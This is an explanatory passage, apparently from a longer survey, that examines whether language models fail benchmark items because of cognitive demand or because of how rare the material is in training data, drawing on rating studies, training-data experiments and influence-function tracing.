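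*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long tasks, calls the assumption that errors are independent "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". It says some runs will probably go well while others go badly wrong at some point, and that there is no reliable way yet to predict which. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* adds that errors are not randomly assigned, so a run with an early mistake may simply have been on a harder task.

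Finding out whether unfamiliar steps cause these failures would require measuring the steps one at a time. *LEAD* (2026) comes close to this with the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. Its prompt contains the best strategy, and in one condition the model sees only the current position and writes a single move and the position that follows. This separates errors in choosing a move from errors in updating the board. Running the same single-step test on a common puzzle and a rare one with equally simple rules would show whether rarity makes a step more likely to fail, without length affecting the result.

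## Comparing demand ratings and frequency as predictors of success

Testers who design their own puzzles or ciphers can vary step count and rarity independently. Ordinary benchmark items weren't designed that way, but there are thousands of them, so a researcher can measure each item's demand and frequency and check which better predicts whether a model gets the item right.

The most detailed attempt to predict success from demand ratings uses ADeLe, a set of rated benchmark items that Zhou and colleagues introduced in a 2025 preprint and published in *Nature* in 2026. The items cover 63 tasks, and 15 models answered them. Accuracy ranged from 10% for Babbage-002, an early OpenAI model, to 84% for o1.

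### From a success curve to an ability

Zhou and colleagues estimate a model's ability on one scale, such as logical reasoning, from a curve of how its success rate falls as the demand rating rises. Few items demand only logical reasoning, so they build the curve from items rated no higher on any other scale. An item with a 2 for logical reasoning and 2 or less on everything else counts toward level 2. They leave out an item with a 2 for logical reasoning and a 5 for specialist knowledge, because a model that fails it may only lack the knowledge.

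Suppose a model gets 95%, 90%, 80%, 60% and 35% of the items right at levels 1 to 5. The model's ability is the level at which a logistic curve through these points crosses 50%, which is about 4.4. Zhou and colleagues instead calculate ability as the area under the curve, which gives nearly the same number when the curve starts near 100%. A model with an ability of 4 therefore gets about half of the level-4 items right.

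The method has two weaknesses. First, the ratings stop at "5 or above", but the charts of model abilities run up to 8. Zhou and colleagues assume that success falls to zero at an imaginary level 20, so any ability estimate above 5 depends partly on that assumption. Second, an item rated 4 on two scales counts toward both curves, so a model's weakness on one scale lowers its estimate on the other. One of the scales is atypicality, which rates how unlikely an item is to have appeared before. If items that demand a lot of reasoning also tend to be atypical, the reasoning curve will fall partly because of rarity.

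### Predicting success on new items

Zhou and colleagues predict whether a model will get a new item right mainly with a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree applies a series of tests, such as whether the logical reasoning rating is above 3, and ends in an estimated chance of success. They train a separate forest for each of the 15 models, using the 18 demand ratings and a rating of how hard the answer is to guess.

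AUROC measures the forest's accuracy as the probability that it scores a randomly chosen item the model got right above a randomly chosen item the model got wrong. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows AUROC averaged over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

| Predictors | New items, familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
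| All 19 scales | 0.838 | 0.811 | 0.747 |
| All except atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.827 | 0.798 | 0.731 |
| Only atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |
| The six most important scales | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.742 |
| One overall difficulty rating | 0.729 | 0.704 | 0.699 |
| Difficulty rating plus Bloom's taxonomy | 0.765 | 0.748 | 0.706 |

For the first row and the last two, the captions in the *Nature* supplement label the middle figure as new benchmarks and the last as new tasks. New benchmarks are harder to predict in every other comparison, so these labels are probably swapped.

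Demand ratings predict success well above chance, even on benchmarks that the forest was not trained on. The probabilities are also realistic on familiar tasks. For example, when the forest gives a group of items an 80% chance of success, the model gets about 80% of them right. Zhou and colleagues report that the forest predicts success better than two methods that work directly from an item's text, one using word vectors and the other a fine-tuned language model, especially on new tasks and benchmarks.

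The most informative comparison is with an overall difficulty rating, which Zhou and colleagues got by asking GPT-4o how difficult each question was on a scale from 1 to 5. The 19 scales beat this rating by 0.109 on familiar tasks but by only 0.048 on new benchmarks, so much of their advantage seems to come from patterns specific to the benchmarks in the training set. Accuracy on new tasks and benchmarks also stopped improving after about eight scales, which Zhou and colleagues suggest may be due to overfitting. GPT-4o may rate an item as hard because of the steps it requires or because its contents are obscure, so the rating doesn't favour either cognitive demand or training-data frequency as the explanation.

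Zhou and colleagues' other method needs no training. It applies the Rasch curve to ability minus demand on each scale, then takes a kind of average of the resulting probabilities. The best version reached 0.757. In the earlier example, the model has abilities 1, 2, 4 and 2 and the item has demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, so the probabilities are 0.73, 0.12, 0.95 and 0.88. Their geometric mean, the fourth root of their product, is 0.52. The preprint treats this item as a clear failure, but the formula gives the model about an even chance of success because its strong abilities make up for the one that falls short. Multiplying the probabilities gives a more sensible 0.07. With 18 scales, however, a probability of 0.9 on every scale would give a product of 0.15, so multiplying would predict failure on items well within the model's ability.

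The models are also old by 2026 standards. Since o1 already scored 84%, newer models probably fail too few items to show much about what makes an item hard for them.

### What the atypicality scale measures

Zhou and colleagues class three scales as extraneous to cognition: atypicality, volume and unguessability. Volume reflects the difficulty added by putting more into an item. Their example is an exercise with ten simple additions that counts as correct only if every answer is right. Each addition is still easy, but there are ten chances to make a mistake. Unguessability runs from 0, for a question that gives its answer away, to 100, for an open-ended one, so a question with four equally plausible options would rate about 75.

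The preprint and the *Nature* supplement both compare forests that use only these three scales with forests that exclude them. In the supplement, the three scales alone reach an accuracy of 0.742 on familiar tasks, but adding them to the other 16 raises accuracy by only 0.011. The other ratings therefore capture most of what these three predict.

Of the three scales behind the 0.742, only atypicality has to do with frequency, so the figure doesn't measure how well familiarity predicts success. Volume mostly reflects how much work an item takes, which counts as demand if demand includes the number of steps. Unguessability depends on the format of the question. Atypicality also seems to be the least important of the three. When Zhou and colleagues shuffled the ratings on one scale at a time and measured how much the predictions got worse, unguessability ranked second of the 19 scales, volume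 eighth and atypicality tenth.

Frequency could still be important despite ranking tenth. When two scales overlap, the forest can partly use one in place of the other, so shuffling either one makes its predictions only slightly worse. Specialist topics are rare in text, so the knowledge scales may capture some of the effect of frequency.

The atypicality rating is also a poor measure of frequency. GPT-4o assigns it by reading the item, without counting anything. The rating reflects how likely the item as a whole is to have appeared before, which is closer to contamination. "What is 23 times 18?" and "What is 24 times 18?" would probably get the same rating, although GPT-J did much worse on multiplications with 23 than with 24. GPT-4o may also be bad at ranking obscure items, as the OLMo models were with obscure entities. Checking its ratings against real counts would be difficult, because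 the developers of the 15 models keep their pretraining corpora secret.

### Dutch word puzzles

*The Shared Word*, by contrast, measures frequency in more detail than demand. Each of its 200 test puzzles gives three clues to one Dutch word. For example, a football coach, a drink similar to eggnog and a lawyer all lead to "advocaat". The table shows how puzzle features correlate with the average accuracy of the models and of nine Dutch speakers.

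| Feature of the puzzle | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of the answer | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Number of entries on the answer's Wikipedia disambiguation page | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Page views of the articles behind the clues | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Average frequency of the clue words | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Frequency of the rarest clue word | −0.07 | 0.01 |
| Length of the answer | −0.13 | −0.14 |

The frequency of the answer matters most, as output probability did with ciphers. But people also found puzzles with common answers easier, so the pattern isn't unique to systems that predict text. The difference between the correlations for models (0.45) and people (0.34) may also be smaller than it looks, because noisier scores usually produce weaker correlations. The human score for each puzzle comes from only three answers, while the model score averages 27 conditions (models, some tested both with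 and without reasoning) over six orders of the clues.

The frequency of the rarest clue word had almost no relation to accuracy. This is only weak evidence that rare words don't make puzzles harder, because the puzzle makers had already removed clues they thought obscure and source articles with fewer than 3,000 views in the previous month. The remaining clues were probably all familiar enough for most models to understand.

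The study correlates accuracy with one feature at a time, so it can't separate the effects of correlated features. Common words tend to have more meanings, and so more entries on their disambiguation pages, and either property could make a puzzle easier. The word frequencies come from a million sentences of Dutch news, not from any model's pretraining corpus. A correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth (0.45 squared) of the variation in the ranking of the puzzles. The rest could be due to demand, such as how many candidate words a solver has to consider and reject, but none of the features measures that.

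### Problems in languages with little text online

The International Linguistics Olympiad is a competition for secondary school students. A typical problem gives sentences in an unfamiliar language with their translations, and contestants work out the grammar and translate new sentences. The problems are supposed to need no prior knowledge of the language. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, 2026) gave models the five individual problems from the 2026 competition before anyone had published them, so the problems could not have been in the models' training data.

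They checked in three ways whether familiarity with a language helped, starting with the amount of text about each language online. Two of the five languages, Central Alaskan Yup'ik and Yélî Dnye, appear in public web collections, with less than one megabyte each. The Yup'ik problem was one of the two best solved, and the Yélî Dnye problem was the worst solved. Five languages are too few to establish a pattern in either direction, and all five are extremely rare, so the comparison is between almost no text and slightly more.

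Sánchez and colleagues also asked nine models multiple-choice questions about the languages and their vocabulary. Models that knew more scored somewhat higher on the problems, with a correlation of 0.38. With only nine models, a correlation must reach about 0.67 to be significant at the 5% level. The test also compares models instead of items, so a generally stronger model could do better on both the questions and the problems. They acknowledge this.

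The third and most direct check removed the language names and all background information from the problems and retested seven models. The average score fell slightly, but not significantly. Only Yélî Dnye showed a clear drop, of 5.8 points, and its name contained a clue, because "dnye" means "language" and one question required that word.

The official jury gave Claude Opus 4.8 a score of 79.5, above the 70 needed for a gold medal, so a model can solve an item about a language it has hardly seen if the item contains all the information needed. People and models also tended to find the same grading criteria hard, with a correlation of 0.57 between the share of contestants and the share of AI systems that met each one. The jury graded only five AI systems, so the share for AI systems is a rough measure and the true agreement may be closer. The simplest explanation is that the same cognitive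 demands made criteria hard for both groups, since the contestants hadn't trained on the models' data. But the languages differ too little in training-data frequency for the study to show how much frequency would matter if some of them were common.

### Fitting demand and frequency together

Each study measures one factor well and the other badly. ADeLe has 16 detailed scales for cognition and knowledge but only one rough estimate of familiarity. The Dutch puzzle study has several measures of frequency but almost none of demand. Comparing ADeLe's 0.838 with the puzzle study's 0.45 would be meaningless because the two numbers measure different things on different items.

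A fair comparison needs both measures for the same items. The researcher fits three statistical models to a language model's answers, one using demand ratings, one using frequency counts, and one using both, and then tests them on new items. Testing on new items matters because an extra predictor almost always improves the fit to the original items, even if it is pure noise. The new items should come from different benchmarks, because otherwise the statistical models may just learn which benchmarks are hard. ADeLe's drop from 0.838 to 0.747 shows how much this can inflate the results.

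If the model with both predictors does no better than the model with demand alone, frequency adds nothing that the ratings miss. If it does clearly better than either one alone, both matter. For two predictors, the share of the variation in difficulty that they explain together is

R² = (r_d² + r_f² − 2 × r_d × r_f × r_df) / (1 − r_df²)

Here r_d is the correlation between demand and difficulty, r_f between rarity and difficulty, and r_df between demand and rarity.

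Suppose that r_d is 0.50 and that r_df is 0.60 because demanding items tend to have rare contents. If rarity has no effect of its own, it still correlates with difficulty at 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.30 because it correlates with demand. If rarity also makes items harder, its correlation with difficulty might be 0.45. The first two columns of figures below show what the researcher would find in each case. In the last column, rarity again has no effect, but the demand ratings contain errors.

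| Predictors | Only demand matters | Rarity matters too | Only demand matters, poor ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | 25% | 25% | 15% |
| Rarity | 9% | 20% | 9% |
| Both | 25% | 29% | 17% |

Adding rarity gains nothing in the first case and about 4 percentage points in the second. In the last case it gains about 2 points, even though rarity has no effect there. With thousands of items, a gain of that size would be statistically significant, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that frequency has its own effect.

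The choice of demand scales also affects the comparison. If the researcher includes the knowledge scales, the analysis will attribute some of the effect of frequency to demand, but if the researcher leaves them out, it will attribute the effect of having to know the facts to frequency. It is best to run the comparison both ways and report both results.

Adding the effects of demand and frequency may miss how they interact. Madhusudan and colleagues found that implausible sentences were harder only when the clauses were deeply nested. A model that adds a single effect for rarity would average that difference over easy and hard items, whereas a random forest can detect such interactions. With all 19 scales, a random forest beat a plain logistic regression by 0.037 on both familiar tasks and new benchmarks.

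### Errors in the ratings

The poor ratings in the example have a *reliability* of 0.60, which means that 60% of the variation in the ratings reflects real differences in demand and 40% is error. Random error in a predictor weakens its correlation with everything else by a known amount:

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

A true correlation of 0.50 therefore appears as 0.50 × √0.60, or about 0.39. Statisticians call this *attenuation*. Demand then appears to explain 15% of the variation in difficulty instead of 25%.

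When the statistical model also includes frequency, error in the demand ratings lowers the weight on demand and raises the weight on rarity, because rarity is correlated with true demand and contains information about it that the ratings missed. In the example, the weight on demand falls from 0.50 to 0.32 and the weight on rarity rises from 0 to 0.15, on a scale where 1 means that the predictor and difficulty rise in step. If the demand ratings are good and the frequency counts are poor, the statistical model instead attributes some of frequency's effect to demand. ADeLe's atypicality scale and word counts from a corpus that the language model never trained on are both rough enough to cause this problem.

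Errors in the answers are less harmful. If a language model's result on an item is partly luck, both predictors look weaker by the same proportion, so a predictor with no real effect still gets a weight of zero.

In ADeLe, the quality of the ratings affected how accurately the forest predicted success. Zhou and colleagues had two other language models rate the items in place of GPT-4o. With DeepSeek-V3's ratings, the forest was almost as accurate as with GPT-4o's. With those of the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC fell from 0.838 to 0.803 on familiar tasks, from 0.811 to 0.764 on new tasks and from 0.747 to 0.714 on new benchmarks. Each drop is two to four times as large as the one from removing atypicality, volume and unguessability. Poor ratings could therefore easily hide a frequency effect of that size or produce a false one.

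A researcher who knows the reliability of the ratings can estimate the true correlation by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the reliability. For example, an observed correlation of 0.39 and a reliability of 0.60 give an estimate of 0.39/√0.60, or about 0.50. Averaging several independent ratings of each item is safer because it reduces the error instead of estimating it. Averaging two sets of ratings that each have a reliability of 0.60 raises the reliability to 0.75, and averaging four sets raises it to 0.86.

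Improving the ratings is also a way to test whether a frequency effect is real. In the example, the false weight on rarity falls from 0.15 with one set of ratings to 0.10 with two and 0.06 with four, whereas a real effect would level off above zero. The test works only if the raters make different mistakes. Four language models trained on similar text might all underrate the same items, and averaging their ratings would not remove that error.

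## Experiments that change the training data

Most evidence that rare items are harder for models comes from correlations, and a regression can control only for the confounds that the analyst measured. An experiment avoids this problem by keeping the items the same and changing the training text. If a model that saw a word 10,000 times passes an item, and an otherwise identical model that saw the word 10 times fails it, the item's cognitive demand can't explain the difference.

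The strongest experiments train several models from scratch on texts that differ in one respect. Kandpal and colleagues, for example, deleted the documents that supported quiz answers and trained a second model. Continuing to train an existing model on altered text takes less compute, but the model keeps what it learned earlier, so the researcher controls only part of its exposure. Statistical tracing provides the weakest evidence. It leaves the training data unchanged and estimates from a finished model how much each training document contributed to an answer.

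### Verbs at controlled frequencies

Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, tested whether BERT had learned the rule that a singular subject takes "adds" and a plural subject takes "add". BERT is a small model that fills in blanks instead of writing from left to right. Given "The section ___ nothing to the info", it passes if it rates "adds" above "add". Many of the test sentences were grammatical nonsense, such as "The sheepdog of basic needs providers reviews a damaging effect", so that only the subject indicated the right form.

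On the nonsense sentences, BERT's error rate was 2.2% when the right form was at least 16 times as common as the wrong one, and 62.5% when the wrong form was at least 16 times as common. For example, "combat", which is also a noun, occurs 102 times as often as "combats". But common verb forms tend to be more common than their competitors, so this comparison can't separate the effect of a form's own frequency from that of its frequency relative to its competitor.

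Wei and colleagues chose 60 verbs, removed every sentence containing them from the training text, and put back a fixed number of those sentences. For nine models, both forms of each verb appeared equally often in the training text, from once to 10,000 times depending on the model. The error rate fell steadily as the number of occurrences rose. For other models, they held one form at 100 or 1,000 occurrences and varied the other between 1 and 10,000. The more common the competing form became, the more often the model wrongly chose it. The total amount of text differed by less than 1% between models, and the test sentences were the same, so the difference in errors came from frequency.

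The errors had two causes. Wei and colleagues trained small classifiers, called *probes*, to read from BERT's internal states whether a subject or verb was singular or plural. For rare verbs, the verb probe was often wrong, and the two probes' combined error rate came close to BERT's own. BERT therefore seemed to have learned the rule but not that a particular verb form was plural, which it learned only after 10 to 100 examples. When one form was much more common than the other, the probe identified the rarer form as well as before, but BERT was still biased toward the common one. This resembles GPT-4's bias toward probable words in cipher tasks. A probe shows only that the information is present, so BERT may have overridden the rule in these cases or never applied it.

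### Learning to compare countries

In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) tracked how a model's reliance on frequency changes during training. They asked it questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Brazil has about 15 times the area, but France appears about three times as often in the pretraining corpus of the OLMo-2 models. Picking the country mentioned more often is still better than guessing, because such countries tend to be larger (the correlation between log frequency and log area is 0.62).

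Chan and colleagues trained models with 163 million parameters on about a billion tokens of OLMo-2's text. Models this small don't learn the task from ordinary text, so they mixed in sentences that state which of two countries is larger. These sentences made up between 0% and 1% of the training data.

At regular points in training, they gave the model each pair of countries in both orders. They fitted a regression to predict the model's choice, whether right or wrong, from the ratio of the two countries' counts in the training data so far, their positions in the question and the ratio of their areas. The importance of each factor is how much worse the regression does without it. For example, if the regression predicted 90% of the choices with all three factors and 75% without frequency, the importance of frequency would be 15 percentage points.

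| Share of comparison sentences | What best predicted the model's choices, in order |
|---|---|
| 0% | Frequency, then position |
| 0.01% | Frequency, then position |
| 0.1% | Frequency, then position, then area |
| 1% | Frequency, then area |

The frequency phase was almost identical in all four conditions, peaking at step 200 of about 7,500 and fading by step 1,000. In the position phase, the model always chose the first country or always chose the last, regardless of the names. When comparison sentences made up 0.1% of the training data, area began to affect the model's choices at around step 2,500. When they made up 1%, this happened within the first 1,000 steps. The questions and their demands stayed the same, so task frequency determined whether the model learned to compare areas at all.

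Chan and colleagues also selected documents and comparison sentences to even out how often each country was mentioned. In the ordinary mixture, the most common country appeared 6,800 times as often as the rarest, and the selection cut this ratio to 11. The frequency phase almost disappeared, and the model learned to use area earlier.

Part of this result is almost inevitable, because a model can't favor common countries if all of them are about equally common. The importance of area may also have risen partly because frequency could no longer stand in for it in the regression. The earlier learning is more informative. But to even out the counts, the researchers had to change the mix of subjects in the training documents, for example by including fewer about American politics and more about fruit in Madagascar. They acknowledge that this could have affected the results.

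### Matching a corpus to a benchmark

The verb and country experiments concern narrow tasks. Kim and colleagues changed the training text and measured the effect on ordinary benchmarks. They used *word-level cross-entropy*, which measures how well the word frequencies of a corpus match those of a benchmark:

cross-entropy = −Σ Q(w) × log2 P(w)

Q(w) is the word w's share of the benchmark, P(w) is its share of the corpus, and the sum covers every distinct word in the benchmark. A lower cross-entropy means a closer match between the two. Suppose "the" makes up half of a tiny benchmark, and "magnet" and "iron" a quarter each. In one corpus, "the" makes up 1/16 of the words and the other two make up 1/4,096 each. The base-2 logarithms are −4 and −12, so the cross-entropy is 0.5 × 4 + 0.25 × 12 + 0.25 × 12 = 8 bits. If "magnet" and "iron" were a quarter as common in the corpus, it would be 9 bits.

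Kim and colleagues trained models of about 0.4, 1.3 and 3.4 billion parameters from scratch on samples of C4, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu (a collection of educational web pages). They also trained the smallest size on OpenWebText. The table gives the cross-entropy and accuracy for the largest models on four of the ten benchmarks.

| Benchmark | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM | C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 11.19 bits, 73.7% | 11.55 bits, 70.2% | 11.65 bits, 60.8% |
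| HellaSwag (completing descriptions) | 11.21 bits, 46.6% | 11.06 bits, 48.5% | 11.04 bits, 49.0% |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 11.62 bits, 75.1% | 11.49 bits, 75.9% | 11.39 bits, 76.3% |
| SWAG (what happens next) | 11.41 bits, 49.4% | 11.10 bits, 52.8% | 11.24 bits, 50.9% |

On each benchmark, the corpus whose words matched it most closely gave the highest accuracy. C4 is the oldest of the three corpora and has the weakest reputation for quality, but it came first on HellaSwag and PIQA, where it was the closest match. The ranking also held on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions, but all three models scored between 23.8% and 25.2% there, which is no better than guessing.

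These corpora also differ in subject and quality, so the researchers then varied the match within a single corpus. For each document, they calculated how much removing it would change the cross-entropy, measured on the pooled words of seven target benchmarks. They then trained models with 1.34 billion parameters on 70 billion tokens each, drawn from the best-matching 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of documents or from the unfiltered corpus.

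In DCLM, accuracy on the target benchmarks rose with each stricter filter. Accuracy rose about 14 percentage points for each one-bit drop in cross-entropy, and the correlation between the two was −0.997. In FineWeb-Edu, the gain was about 8 points per bit. Scores on four benchmarks that the filter had not targeted showed no consistent trend, though they should have risen too if the filter had simply kept better-written documents.

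The correlation of −0.997 comes from only five averages, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. The strictest filter lowered the cross-entropy of DCLM by about a quarter of a bit and raised accuracy by three or four points. The slope of 14 points per bit therefore describes a narrow range, and filtering might not be able to lower cross-entropy by a whole bit.

### What the filtering experiment can show

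The filtering experiment shows that changing the training data can change a benchmark score while the demands of the questions stay the same. It doesn't show that the frequency of individual words was responsible. A document that contains "magnet" and "iron" is probably about magnets, so a filter that selects for these words also gives the model more text about the subject. The experiment also compares whole benchmarks, so it gives little evidence about why one science question is harder than another.

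The scoring method limits the conclusions further. For each multiple-choice question, a program picked the option to which the model gave the highest probability, and the model didn't write an answer. A model can score well this way because the right option is likely as text, so training data whose wording is closer to the test's could raise the score without improving the model's reasoning. The models also had at most 3.4 billion parameters and wrote no chains of thought. Cross-entropy failed to predict which corpus would do best on tests of grammar, arithmetic and languages other than English. Kim and colleagues expected this because cross-entropy ignores word order and combinations of facts.

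Contamination could produce the same pattern, because test questions in a corpus would improve both its match to the benchmark and the score. Kim and colleagues searched samples of up to a million documents from each corpus for runs of 13 words that also appeared in benchmark items. For nine of the twelve benchmarks they checked, fewer than 0.3% of items had a match in any sample. On SWAG and two other benchmarks with almost no matches, the better-matched corpus still gave the better score. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, had the most matches (11% in FineWeb-Edu), but the test already supplies the passage, and seeing the passage in training doesn't reveal the answer. Kim and colleagues could not rule out contamination on SciQ, a science quiz, or MMLU.

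They also removed the flagged documents from DCLM, filtered it again and trained a new model. The gain over unfiltered text fell from 4.1 points to 3.4, so exact overlap explains at most a small part of the gain. But a search for exact runs of words misses paraphrased questions, and the filter used the words of the benchmarks. Kim and colleagues therefore describe the gain as an upper limit on what better matching could achieve when the test is known in advance.

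### Continuing to train a larger model

Kim and colleagues tried the filter on a 30-billion-parameter model that had already finished one stage of pretraining. One copy continued training on about 2 trillion tokens of the developer's usual mixture, and another on 200 billion tokens in which the web text had passed the filter.

| Version | MMLU | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 71.2% | 44.5% |
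| Usual mixture, about 2 trillion tokens | 75.6% | 48.6% |
| Filtered web text, 200 billion tokens | 74.3% | 48.8% |

The filtered text produced most of the improvement with a tenth of the tokens. However, the reported comparison doesn't include a copy of the model that continued training on 200 billion unfiltered tokens, which might have done nearly as well if most of the improvement from the usual mixture came early. Most of the model's learning also happened in the first stage, so the experiment can't show how it would have done without that stage.

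### Tracing answers to documents

When retraining is too expensive, researchers can estimate what it would show. An *influence function* estimates how much the log probability of an answer would change if one training document counted slightly more:

influence = −(effect of the parameters on the answer) × (curvature)⁻¹ × (effect of the parameters on the document's loss)

The *loss* measures how badly the model predicts a text, and the curvature describes how sharply the total training loss rises when the parameters move. An imaginary model has one parameter. At its current value, the answer's log probability has a slope of 3, the document's loss has a slope of −0.4, and the curvature is 2. The influence is −3 × 1/2 × (−0.4) = 0.6. It is positive because training on the document raises the parameter, which makes the answer more probable. For a real model, the curvature is a table with a row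 and a column for every parameter, which is too large to calculate, so researchers approximate it.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) applied this method to two models from Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They estimated how much each of 5 million pretraining documents influenced each model's answers to 40 factual questions, such as how high the tallest mountain is, and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions required doing two-step arithmetic, finding the slope of a line through two points, or solving simple equations.

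A document that influenced the answer to one slope question tended to influence the answers to other slope questions too, even though the numbers were different. Factual questions mostly showed no such correlation, so each fact depended on its own documents. Individual documents also had less influence on the reasoning answers than on the factual ones, relative to the amount of information in the answer.

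Ruis and colleagues then searched the 500 most influential documents for the answer to each question. For the smaller model, they found it for 55% of the factual questions but for only two reasoning questions. For the larger model, they found it for 30% of the factual questions and none of the reasoning questions. Missing answers in the sample don't fully explain the reasoning results, because for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, lower-ranked documents in the sample contained answers to individual steps. For slope questions, the top documents often gave a formula or a short program for calculating a slope, and such documents appeared in the larger model's top 100 for all 20 questions.

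This evidence suggests that the models learned a procedure from worked examples instead of recalling sums, but frequency could still matter. If a hundred documents each explain how to calculate a slope, each has a small influence because removing it alone would change little, but a model that had seen none of them might fail. The relevant count is then task frequency, the number of documents that teach the procedure.

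Influence estimates have other limits:

- The sample contained 2.5 billion tokens, only part of the pretraining corpus. The most influential documents for reasoning may be so rare that the sample missed them, which would reverse the conclusion. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely because the documents they found were clearly relevant.
- The approximation covers only some of the model's parameters and ignores the effect of later training on instructions. It also estimates changes in the probability of an answer, which may not match changes in accuracy.
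- Some of the correlation between reasoning questions came from the way the documents set out their steps. Control questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning mostly didn't show the correlation, so formatting can't explain all of it.
- The researchers chose types of reasoning question that the models got right at least 80% of the time. The results therefore show how models succeed on easy items and say little about why they fail on hard ones.

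Ruis and colleagues tested the method once by removing data. They deleted the documents it ranked most influential from a smaller set used for further training, then retrained a 7-billion-parameter model. Accuracy fell significantly more than when they deleted the same number of documents at random. This supports the rankings, but on a much smaller scale than pretraining.

### Repetition and variety

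Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model has to see the same information many times to memorise it. In the top documents for the smaller Cohere model, the factual answers appeared 30 times across 22 questions.

Learning a rule depends more on the variety of training examples. On Wei and colleagues' nonsense sentences, BERT made errors on 15.6% of items whose subject and verb had occurred together in training, and on 17.6% of items whose subject and verb had not. A model that had learned only which pairs occur together would have been wrong on half of the unseen pairs. BERT had applied the subject-verb agreement rule to new combinations, although it needed repeated examples of each verb to learn whether the verb was singular or plural.

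The country comparisons show a similar division. Chan and colleagues left 20% of the country pairs out of the comparison sentences and tested the model on those pairs. By late in training, area affected its choices about as much for these pairs as for pairs it had seen. The model could not have memorised these comparisons, though it may have worked out a ranking of countries from the others. The researchers increased the share of comparison sentences by repeating the same statements, so repeating a varied set was enough for the model to generalise.

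A model can also learn useful procedures from data that contains none of the words or numbers in the test. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) found that training models first on abstract sequences generated by simple algorithms improved their later training on ordinary language, code or mathematics. According to *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025), particular kinds of generated data strengthen particular algorithmic skills.

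None of these experiments varied repetition and variety separately. A direct test would train one model on 10,000 different multiplications once each and another on 100 multiplications 100 times each, then test both on new ones. If the first model did much better, how often a test item's numbers appear in the training data would be a poor guide to its difficulty, and how many different examples of the procedure appear there would be a better one.

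### Scale and further training

Reliance on frequency weakens during training, at least for comparing countries. Chan and colleagues repeated their analysis on saved versions of four OLMo-2 models trained only on natural text. In all four, frequency mattered first, then position. The table shows what happened later and how many country comparisons each model got right at the end of the main stage of pretraining.

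| Parameters | When area began to predict the choices | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | Never | 61% |
| 7 billion | Never | 65% |
| 13 billion | After about 1 trillion tokens | 74% |
| 32 billion | After about 400 billion tokens | 85% |

The largest model learned to use area after less than half as much text as the 13-billion-parameter model, which fits Huang and colleagues' finding that larger models learn rarer tasks. Chan and colleagues did not alter the OLMo-2 models' training data, so frequency is only a likely cause of the early phase there, but the evidence is fairly good. At the earliest saved checkpoint of the largest model, frequency was the best predictor in 15 of 18 versions of the tasks, which also covered films, universities and people. These included eight of the nine versions that asked for the smaller or earlier item, where picking the more common name is usually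 wrong, so partial knowledge of the answers would not produce that pattern.

Late in training, the small models were still more accurate when the correct country was the more common of the two. A fair test of whether the frequency effect has gone should therefore compare accuracy on items with rare and common correct answers, not just measure overall accuracy.

The filtering experiment weakly suggests that larger models depend less on a close match between training data and test. On FineWeb-Edu, the filter raised accuracy on the target benchmarks by 2.7 points for the 1.34-billion-parameter model and by 1.8 points for the 3.33-billion-parameter model. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the larger model may have gained less because the questions were easier for it, leaving less room to improve.

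Training after pretraining can also weaken a model's preference for common answers. Zhang and colleagues showed this by retraining one layer of Llama 3 8B on cipher and counting tasks. They tested the model on the same kinds of task, so their results don't establish whether reinforcement learning on mathematics and code would also weaken frequency effects on unrelated tasks. Testing that would require comparing copies of one model with and without the reinforcement learning.

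## Whether an item has the same difficulty for every model

Two models that differ only in their training text can fail different items. Kandpal and colleagues made quiz questions harder for a model by deleting documents from its training text, and Wei and colleagues did the same with verbs. Models from different developers differ in training text, size, design and later training. If cognitive demand determines difficulty, items should rank in about the same order of difficulty for all of these models, but if exposure in training determines it, the order for each model should depend on that model's training text.

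Agreement between models about which items are hard doesn't show whether demand or frequency is the cause, because the models' training corpora are so similar. Kandpal and colleagues found that public web collections rank quiz facts by frequency almost identically. Models trained on such collections would mostly fail on the same facts even if exposure were the only cause. Disagreement is more informative because demand alone would not produce it, but it could have causes other than exposure.

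### One difficulty for all models

The Rasch formula gives each item the same difficulty for every test-taker, an assumption called *invariance*. Suppose models A and B both have ability 1, but an item has difficulty 0 for A and 2 for B, perhaps because only A's training data covered the subject. A succeeds 73% of the time and B 27%. An analyst who fits one difficulty to both models gets a value near 1, which predicts 50% for each, too low for A and too high for B.

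Shortened benchmarks depend on each item having the same difficulty for every model. To save money, researchers estimate item difficulties from many models' answers, pick a small set of informative items, and estimate a new model's ability from only those. Suppose that half the items in a benchmark have difficulty 0 for model A and 2 for model B, and the other half the reverse. Both models score 50% on the whole benchmark. If a 20-item version contains 15 items that are easier for A and 5 that are easier for B, A should score about 62% and B about 38%. With a pooled difficulty of 1 for every item, the analyst would estimate A's ability at 1.47 and B's at 0.53, although both are actually 1. With ten items of each kind, the errors would cancel out.

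A shift in difficulty that affects every item equally can't be detected from the answers, because the formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty. If every item were harder for B by 2, B's answers would look like those of a model whose ability is lower by 2. Analysts therefore have to decide which differences count as ability. *The Masked Advantage* (2026), a study of cultural knowledge in several languages, assumes that a multiple-choice question is equally difficult in every language and attributes any difference between languages to the model's ability. If translation into a language made some questions harder, this method would record the model as less able in that language.

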